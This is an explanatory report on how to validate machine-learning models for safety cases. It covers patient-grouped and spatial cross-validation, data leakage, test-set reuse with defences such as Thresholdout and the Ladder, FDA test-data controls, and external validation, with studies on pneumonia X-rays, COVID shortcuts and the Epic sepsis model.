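Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured how cross-validation error changes when the same person's records can appear in both the training and test data. Their model had to recognise whether people were sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or going up or down stairs, using 10,299 motion-sensor records of 2.56 seconds each from phones carried by 30 people. When they assigned records to folds at random, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they kept all of a person's records in the same fold, the error was 27% with two people. It fell to 9% with 30 people and two folds, and to about 7% with 30 people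 and 30 folds.

They explain the difference with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records. If the records are split at random, the model only has to learn that the person who walks at 0.4 is healthy, and it scores 100%. If each person's records stay together, the model has to classify people who were not in its training data, and it scores about 50%.

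Only the second score is relevant to an app that will diagnose new users. For an app that follows one patient over time, Saeb and colleagues accept having that patient in both the training and test sets if the records in the two sets come from different times. To claim that a model works at new clinics, a team would have to make each clinic a separate fold.

Saeb and colleagues used simulated data to work out the true error, and splitting by person came much closer to it than splitting by record. They also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had split by record. Among the studies that reported usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by person. The studies had different tasks and patients, so the splitting method may not account for the whole gap.

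Max Little, who reviewed the paper before publication, objected in a commentary, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, that splitting the data by person does not stop a flexible model from learning to recognise individuals instead of the disease. Keeping each person's data in a single fold can expose the resulting errors, but it does not make the model learn to recognise the disease.

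### How far apart should the folds be?

Places do not fall into natural groups the way people do. Neighbouring patches of forest resemble each other, and the resemblance fades gradually with distance. Ecologists who map forests from satellite data have argued for years about what this means for cross-validation, and the same question arises for any system that will operate in places where nobody collected data.

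*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that predicts the mass of living trees from satellite, climate and terrain data. The tree data came from forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five central African countries, combined into about 60,000 squares a kilometre across. In ten-fold cross-validation with random folds, R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.53. It fell to 0.14 when the researchers grouped the squares into 44 regional clusters and tested on one cluster at a time. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere.

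They also tested single squares after removing all training data within a given distance. R² was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at 50 kilometres, and practically zero beyond 100. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the one given satellite and climate data. The latter had apparently used those data as a rough indicator of location and predicted values close to those of neighbouring squares.

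In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied that separating the folds like this can overstate a model's error. They treated an existing map of forest mass in part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error. For each of three sampling patterns, they drew 500 sets of 500 training squares. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the squares were spread over the whole area, but understated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overstated the error in all three patterns, because they tested the model mainly at places far from its training data, while much of a well-sampled map is close to some training point.

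The two results are compatible. The African inventories form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues agree that random cross-validation is too optimistic for such data. Roberts and colleagues (2017), who favour testing in separate blocks, had already warned that blocks can force a model to extrapolate and so exaggerate its errors. Ploton and colleagues' result is the better guide to how the model performs in unsampled forest, but it understates the model's accuracy for a square next to an inventory plot.

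Wadoux and colleagues prefer to avoid cross-validation by choosing test locations at random from the whole map and taking new measurements there. This gives an unbiased estimate even if some test locations are next to training locations, because places near the training data and places far from it appear in the test set in roughly their true proportions. The method works well when a team can visit any location it chooses. A team testing a car that will drive on roads nobody has filmed would have to run a new data-collection campaign.

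Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, offer a compromise for teams that cannot collect new data. They measure how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point, then arrange the folds so that held-out points are at similar distances from the training data. If the training points cover the map evenly, the folds are nearly random, and if the points are clustered, the folds become large separate blocks. In a rerun of the Amazon simulation with additional sampling patterns, this method gave reliable estimates for evenly spread, patchy and clustered data.

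Matching the folds by distance failed when the model had to predict an entirely new region. Both the matched folds and ordinary spatial blocks made the model look better than it was, even though their distances matched better than those of random folds. Linnenbrink and colleagues conclude that a cross-validation score applies only to situations that resemble the folds, and recommend restricting both the predictions and the accuracy claim to places where that holds.

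For a stop-sign detector trained on footage from 20 towns, the team should choose the folds according to where the car will drive, rather than assign frames at random. If the car will stay in those towns, the team can keep whole drives together and spread each town's drives across the folds. If the car will go to similar towns elsewhere, each fold should consist of whole towns.

### Cross-validation in a safety case

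In AMLAS, cross-validation fits best in the development stage, before anyone accesses the verification data. It works well for choosing between two designs because it tests both on the same folds, so some of the chance variation affects them equally. Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, easier than estimating either model's error.

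When data are very scarce, nested cross-validation that keeps all data from each patient or site in one fold may be the best performance evidence available. It supports a claim about the average error of models trained in this way, on this much data from this source. The safety case also needs an argument that the final model's error is close to that average. A team could compare the models from the folds on the same set of new images, which need no labels. If the models nearly always agree, the final model is unlikely to be much worse than average. If they often disagree, the average is weak evidence about any one of them.

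The folds contain only data the team collected, however it arranges them. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* states the underlying assumption that the link between the measurements and the answer must be the same in future samples as in the present ones. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients on a portable machine that leaves a faint mark on each image. The mark will appear in every fold, every model can learn to use it, and the cross-validation score will be excellent. Cross-validation also cannot show how a model performs in conditions missing from the data. Sahu and Carlan had to add artificial snow to their images to expose their recogniser's weakness.

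If the data come from several hospitals, leaving out one hospital at a time is a harder test, and a large drop in performance at any of them is a useful warning. But the held-out hospitals are still not external data. The final model trains on all of them, so none is left to test it on. To show that this model works at a hospital outside the collection, the team needs data from such a hospital.

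## When does a held-out test set stop being independent?

A held-out test set measures a finished model fairly as long as nothing about the test cases has influenced the model. Information about the cases can leak into training before the first test. Developers can also introduce influence later if they test many versions on the same cases and use the scores to decide what to build next. Either way, the resulting score looks like any other score on unseen data.

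### How test data leak into a model

The simplest form of leakage is a duplicate that appears in both the training and test sets. A team that merges two collections of scans may not notice that both contain the same patient, and may then split that patient's scans between the two sets. Splitting neighbouring video frames has nearly the same effect, because the frames are almost identical.

Preparing the data can also create duplicates. Developers who have few scans of a rare disease often add copies of them so that the disease has more influence on training. If they make ten copies of each scan and then hold out 20% of the files at random, almost every copied scan in the test set will have an identical copy in the training set. Developers can avoid this by splitting the data first and copying only the training scans.

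Other preparation steps estimate something from the data, such as the average brightness of the images or the likely value of a missing measurement. Developers should calculate these estimates from the training data alone and apply them unchanged to the test data. Using test data to fill in missing values can change a score a great deal, though including test frames in an average over a million frames will hardly change it.

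Some inputs reveal the answer the model is meant to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. Splitting the records differently would not expose this fault, because every subset would still include that input. Someone who knows the field has to check whether each input will be available when the model is in use, and whether a prediction based on it would still be worth making.

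### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers reporting such errors in a total of 294 studies across 17 scientific fields. They sort the errors into eight types.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | Reporting the score on the training data |
| | Preparation using all the data | Copying rare cases before the split |
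| | Choice of inputs using all the data | Picking the most promising genes before the split |
| | Duplicates | The same scan in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | Inputs that stand in for the answer | Blood pressure drugs as a sign of high blood pressure |
| Test data that do not match the claim | Test data older than training data | Training on 2020 records and testing on those from 2018 |
| | Dependent samples | Images of one patient in both sets |
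| | Biased sampling | Leaving borderline cases of autism out of the test |

The last type stretches the usual meaning of leakage. Leaving out borderline cases gives the model no information about the test data, but it makes the test too easy. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it inflates scores, as the other types do. The remedy is different, though, because the team needs other test cases rather than a cleaner split of the existing ones.

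Kapoor and Narayanan did not sample studies systematically, so their count of 294 does not show how common leakage is. They call it a lower bound because most of the reviews they drew on checked only the text of each study, not its code. By May 2024, the project's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, which together reported errors in 648 studies. Some reviews found errors in most of the studies they examined, including all 17 in a review of satellite imaging and 156 of 171 in a review of legal research.

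### Predicting civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected some of the errors and recalculated the results. They examined 12 studies on predicting civil wars with published code and data. Four claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and those same four contained leakage.

In one of them, Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The random forest scored 0.94, while three logistic regression models scored between 0.69 and 0.90.

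The study's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), traces the error to how missing values were filled in. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 input variables had no test values at all. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with software that used the training and test data together, including the column that recorded whether a war had begun. The software therefore gave war cases and peace cases different values. For agricultural exports as a share of the economy, the real figures for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the filled-in figures in the training data did not overlap at all. Those for peace cases fell in a narrow range, which was nearly the same in the test set. A random forest can learn such a range, whereas logistic regression can only learn that risk rises or falls as exports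 increase.

When Kapoor and Narayanan filled in the missing values using only the training data, the random forest's score fell to 0.64, below the 0.68 of the best older model. They had to switch software to do this, so the leak may not account for the whole drop. They also warn that a test set with 95% of its values missing is poor even without leakage.

Two published critiques had already led Muchlinski and colleagues to revise their code, but the revised code still contained the error. Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have found any of the four studies' errors by reading the papers. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they separated the data, chose the inputs and drew the test set. An assessor of a safety case could ask for the same answers, but would need the code and data to check them.

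### What repeated testing does

Suppose the stop-sign team tests its detector on the same 1,000 held-out images every Friday. It keeps each change that raises the score and drops each one that lowers it. No test image enters the training data. But some changes raise the score only because they happen to suit these 1,000 images, and the team keeps them along with the real improvements. After a year and fifty rounds of selection, the score partly reflects a chance fit to these images.

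The damage depends on whether earlier scores influence later models. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard formula for k models that developers fix before seeing any test results. With n test cases, the chance that any of the k scores differs from the model's true error rate by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n). For 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 for 100 models and 8.0 for 10,000. The formula holds for any true error rate, so its margins are conservative. For a single model with an error rate near 5%, the usual margin is only about 1.4 points. Even so, testing many models widens the margin fairly little if the developers choose them all in advance.

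The formula no longer applies when the choice of models depends on earlier test scores. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. Someone submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each case. With 1,000 test cases and 1,000 lists, about half the lists are kept, and they are right on about 51.3% of the cases on average. Their majority vote is right on about 71%. On new cases it is right half the time, so the test score is about 21 points too high. The formula gives a margin of 7.3 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

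A held-out test set can lose its independence during ordinary development if its results influence choices about the model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out ones. Each case had 10,000 random measurements and an unrelated label. The analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training data, and kept only those that showed a similar correlation in the held-out data. A classifier built from the best 500 scored 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each measurement against the held-out data made that data unsuitable as a final test, even though such checks look like good practice. Nested cross-validation can prevent this when software makes every choice, but it cannot rerun the decisions of engineers who have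 already seen the results.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the developers and the held-out data. For a team that wants to know the accuracy of its models, it works like this:

1. The team sets a threshold, say 4 percentage points, and a budget, the number of times the program may reveal a held-out score.
2. For each model the team submits, the program calculates the accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
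3. If the two differ by less than the threshold, which the program shifts by a small random amount, it returns the training accuracy.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy plus some random noise, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

For a model with 97% accuracy in training and 95% on the held-out data, the method would usually report 97%. For one with 99% and 91%, it would report a figure near 91%. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. It adds noise to its answers so that they hardly depend on any single test case, which means developers cannot tune a model to particular cases.

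When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the false 63% disappeared. In a second simulation, 20 of the measurements really were related to the label, and the analyst could still build a good classifier from them. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a method for confirming scientific findings before publication that handles a wider range of hypotheses.

Thresholdout is better suited to exploration than to supporting a safety claim. With a threshold of 4 points, the program can report an error rate of 3% when the rate on the held-out data is 6%, which would hide a breach of a 5% limit. Neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so every model with a held-out error rate well above the threshold would use up some of the budget.

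The mathematical guarantee also requires a lot of data. For 100 queries, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem requires about 5.5 million held-out cases for each unit of budget. They say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their simulations.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning contests, in which entrants submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It reveals a new score only when an entrant clearly beats their own previous best:

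1. The organiser sets a step size, say 1 percentage point.
2. For each entry, the program calculates the error rate on the hidden test data.
3. If the error rate is lower than the best so far by more than the step, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it repeats the old best.

If the best error rate so far is 6%, an entry with 5.4% gets the answer 6%, and one with 4.8% gets 5%. The entrant doesn't see small changes in the error rate, which are mostly luck. In a second version, the organiser does not have to choose a step, because the program compares the new entry with the previous best on each test case and uses the standard error of the difference.

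Blum and Hardt tried their attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Under the scoring system of Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, the scores quickly became far too good. With the Ladder, the bias stayed within the range that chance would produce among the same number of random entries. The proven guarantee is much weaker, allowing an error of more than 30 points for 100 entries and 1,000 test cases.

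The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If five teams in a company each query the test set and share what they learn, the company could need five times as much test data.

### Do developers overfit their test sets in practice?

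Blum and Hardt found a hint that real developers overfit to a test set less than the theory allows. They reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 entries from 200 teams, and found little overfitting even under Kaggle's ordinary scoring. Their explanation is that a developer who uses the test set only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the old one is in effect following the Ladder.

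In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this on a larger scale. For years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. When they did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

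Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder than the old ones, and that the classifiers could not cope with even this small change. The results don't fit the other explanation, that developers had tuned their models to the old test images over years of reuse. In that case, the later gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new images. Instead, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new set, and the better models lost less accuracy.

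*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle contests. Entrants could see the public scores throughout, while the final scores came from separate data that the organisers used only once. The comparison found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Later work helps explain both results. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues had selected the new images. After correcting for this bias, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania and colleagues, 2019) proved that reuse does less damage when models make similar predictions. A hundred models that fail on mostly the same images have far fewer chances to score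 well by luck than a hundred unrelated models.

These findings are more reassuring for research than for safety cases. Researchers mainly want to know which model is better, and the ImageNet rankings stayed largely the same on the new images. A safety claim depends on the error rate itself, so a detector that misses 4% of signs on the old images and 15% on the new ones fails a 5% limit whatever its rank. Contest entrants also know that overfitting the public scores gains them nothing, because fresh data will decide the prize, but a manufacturer whose approval depends on the reused test set could benefit from overfitting it.

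### Keeping a test set usable

The safest practice is to use a test set only once. Where that is too expensive, a team can restrict access to the data, put someone outside the development team in charge of it, limit what that person reports, and retire test cases after use.

Limiting the feedback helps more than it may seem. If the custodian reports only "pass" or "fail" and the team stops at the first pass, every result before a new test must have been a fail. The team's tenth model is therefore the one it would have built after any nine fails, whatever the test images contained. In effect, the team has fixed all ten models in advance, and for 1,000 cases the formula gives a margin of 5.5 points. If the team carries on after passes as well, ten answers allow for up to 1,023 different models, and the margin rises to 7.3 points. Dwork and colleagues use the same kind of counting argument.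 The argument fails if the custodian reveals more than the result, for example that most of the misses were in low sun.

The FDA has turned these ideas into a protocol for software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers tests of the software alone, and *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers studies of clinicians using it. The FDA first issued both in 2012 and still listed the September 2022 versions as final in 2026. They are recommendations, and manufacturers may propose another approach.

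FDA discourages reuse of test data but accepts that new cases are hard to obtain. A manufacturer that wants to reuse cases should show that this does not bias the results unreasonably, and should apply five controls:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- Retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times a case can be used.
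- Keep the data behind a "firewall", so that only the regulatory assessment team has access and others see only summary results.
- Log each use, with who had access, the test conditions and the summary results.

For studies with clinicians, FDA adds a sixth control, new readers for each study, because people can remember cases too.

The log should show that no data leaked between the training and test sets and that the manufacturer stopped changing the algorithm before the test. It should also show how often the manufacturer had already used the same test cases. It has to include tests the manufacturer never reported to the FDA. Otherwise, a manufacturer could test twenty versions and submit only the best one.

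The FDA also does not allow manufacturers to add cases to the test set based on how the device performed on them, although manufacturers may add cases that clinicians find difficult. A manufacturer therefore could not use Sahu and Carlan's defect-based method to build the test set.

Suppose a manufacturer has 5,000 scans that each show a lung nodule, and draws 1,000 at random for each test. About 200 of the scans in the second test will also have been in the first. The FDA asks for results on the reused and new cases separately, as well as overall. If the software finds 96% of the nodules in the 200 reused scans and 91% in the 800 new ones, the gap is nearly three times its standard error, a strong sign that the developers have tuned the software to the old cases. A gap of 2 points could easily be chance, so a comparison with this few reused scans can reveal only serious tuning.

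The guidance does not say how many uses count as "small", and developers can tune their models even to summary results. A manufacturer could reduce both problems by setting the limit at two uses, telling developers only whether the model passed, and moving retired scans into the training data. It would then have to remove any other scans of the same patients from the test database.

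## What does testing on data from another source reveal?

Firewalls and limits on reuse can keep test cases hidden from developers, but the cases may still come from the same hospitals, scanners and staff as the training data. Testing on data from another source, which medical researchers call external validation, can reveal that a model depends on something peculiar to the source of its training data.

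### A later period, another place or another setting

External data can differ from the training data in time, place or kind of setting. For a stop-sign detector trained on footage from cars in Leeds, external data could be footage of the same streets two years later, footage from Cardiff, or footage from a lorry, whose camera sits higher.

Testing on data from a later period is usually easiest, because hospitals and vehicle fleets keep collecting data anyway. It can reveal changes in patients, equipment or practice, but much about the source stays the same. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.76 on test images from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection period ran eleven months longer.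 The two periods overlapped, so the passage of time may not explain the whole gap.

Testing at another site usually changes the equipment, staff and patients all at once, which makes the test harder to pass and the result harder to explain. Testing in another type of setting changes the kind of case, for instance from hospital inpatients to people who walk into a clinic. A manufacturer that sells to both hospitals and clinics therefore needs data from both.

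### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They divided the NIH and Mount Sinai patients among training, tuning and test sets, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and measured the AUC of each.

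| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks did worse at each other's hospital than at their own. The third scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's images separately.

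The pooled score is so high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three-quarters of the pooled pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so a model that recognised only the hospital would get all of those pairs right. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images only by the pneumonia rate at the hospital each came from, the AUC was 0.861.

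A separate network identified which hospital had produced the image for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most parts of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

To test whether the pneumonia networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. Developers who looked only at the held-out score would have chosen the second network, although it was probably worse. This is not certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia,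 so each Indiana figure is uncertain by about 0.09.

The more reassuring results are uncertain too. The NIH network did not score significantly lower in Indiana than on NIH data, but the 95% interval for its Indiana score ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so a large drop is still possible.

The same problem can occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images by eye.

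### Shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and shortcuts that don't

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the development data but may not predict it in other data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut for telling the two groups apart.

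DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first data set combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. In the second, the COVID-19 X-rays and the others all came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from separate collections and different periods. Networks trained on the first set had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that set and 0.76 on the second set. Networks trained on the second set had an AUC of 0.995 on its held-out images and 0.70 on the first set, so drawing all the images from one region had not prevented the drop in performance.

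The researchers also considered other explanations for the gap. It appeared in simpler models too. The two data sets defined a positive case differently, but the gap remained when the researchers counted Valencian images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues got more direct evidence by editing the images. In one example, they replaced the left-right marker on a negative X-ray with the marker from a positive one, and the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the estimate much less.

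External data exposed this shortcut because the markers differ between hospitals, but it will not expose a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if more men than women test positive at both the old and the new hospital, a network can score above chance at both without detecting any disease. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case. X-rays that show a collapsed lung often also show the chest tube inserted to treat it, so a model that detects the tube could pass tests at many hospitals and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis. Testing at another hospital would reveal this fault only if the test included patients who had not yet been treated.

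Developers can also look for shortcuts without data from another hospital. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the data contain that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays and none in three others. It can find only shortcuts that someone has built a detector for.

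### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also do badly elsewhere because its developer and its users disagree about what counts as a correct answer. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used American electronic health record system, scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

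The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria that it thought mattered more to patients. One of the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect are infected, much as a model can predict high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood pressure drugs.

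Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site.

However, each site had first tuned the model on its own historical records, so the tuned model was tested on a later period rather than at another place. This is a fair test of what these hospitals run, but it doesn't show how the model would perform at a hospital that skipped the tuning.

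The AUC also leaves out two facts that a safety case would need. First, the sites needed very different alert thresholds. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Second, the results exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means that the model gave a warning in about 42% of all cases there.

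### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same training data, design and held-out score can behave differently on data from another source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many such models. The models differ because training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples.

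Suppose every stop sign in the training footage is both octagonal and bright red. One training run might produce a detector that relies mainly on shape, and another run one that relies mainly on colour. Both find 97% of the signs in held-out footage, where the signs are also bright red, and no amount of such footage would show the difference between them. In a town where the sun has faded the signs, the first detector might still find 96% and the second only 70%.

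D'Amour and colleagues tested this outside medicine by training 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random choices made in training. The classifiers' accuracy was almost identical on the standard test images but varied much more on pixelated ones. The same happened with networks that detect diabetic eye disease when they were tested on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

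In Zech and colleagues' pooled data, recognising the hospital raised the held-out score, so training favoured the shortcut. Underspecification is a different problem. In the stop-sign example, both detectors have the same held-out score, so the team can test them on footage of faded signs and switch to the better one without lowering that score. But that footage then becomes tuning data, and the final test needs footage from yet another source.

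Underspecification also means that an external result may not hold after retraining, because it applies to one particular set of parameters. If the team retrains the same network on the same data with a new random start, the held-out score will probably stay the same, but the external score may change. Training several copies and testing them all on external data would show how much the external score can vary.

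### Why scores fall

A model can score lower on external data because the new patients are harder to diagnose, so a lower score doesn't prove that it learned a shortcut. Epic's second model did worse at hospitals where more of the sepsis cases developed after admission, and Wong, Currey and colleagues cite earlier research that such cases are harder to predict. If only the mix of patients differs, reweighting the original results to match the new mix, as for the foggy valley, will reproduce the lower score. Any remaining difference means that something else has changed.

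Different equipment may also explain a drop in performance, and testers can check this by scanning the same patients on both machines. The sources might define their labels differently too. Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Testers can relabel a sample from both sources under one definition, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

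Zech and colleagues point out that a model may also score higher on external data if a doctor picked clear examples for the test set. A good score on such easy cases is poor evidence of safety.

Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, can change what a result means even if the model recognises the disease equally well everywhere. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the patients with the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of those without it. The share of positive results that are right is

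(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a hospital where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model flags 180 of the 200, along with 80 of the 800 others. A positive result is correct in 180 of 260 cases, or 69%. In a screening clinic where 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model flags 18 of the 20, along with 98 of the 980 others, so a positive result is correct in only 18 of 116 cases, or 16%. Doctors at the clinic may learn to ignore the alerts, although the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the hospital.

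Zech and colleagues' NIH network had the same problem on real images. With thresholds set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, its specificity was 25% at the NIH and 21% at Mount Sinai. A positive result was right 1.5% of the time at the NIH but 40% of the time at Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was much more common. Comparing only the positive results would suggest that the network worked better at Mount Sinai, although it was worse there at telling patients with pneumonia from those without it. Testers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each site, and calculate how often a positive result will be right from the prevalence where the model will be used.

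### How many medical devices have had such a test?

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract information from the FDA's public summaries for 1,227 of the 1,247 AI devices authorised up to July 2025. The share of devices whose summaries mentioned testing at two or more sites rose from 20% to over 50% between 1995 and 2025. The share with a prospective test, for which researchers collect new data instead of using existing records, stayed around 10%.

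These figures are approximate, because the language model agreed with human readers about multi-site testing in only 86% to 90% of the summaries they checked. The figures also measure multi-site testing, which is different from external testing. Li and colleagues count a test at two hospitals as multi-site even if both supplied training data, but not a test at a single outside hospital, where the data are external. The share of authorised devices tested on external data could therefore be higher or lower than half.

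External validation is more common in published research. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) found it in 69 of 91 studies of AI models for brain imaging. Evidence of benefit to patients is much rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found that only three of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 had been tested on patient outcomes.

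### Does passing at one hospital help the next?

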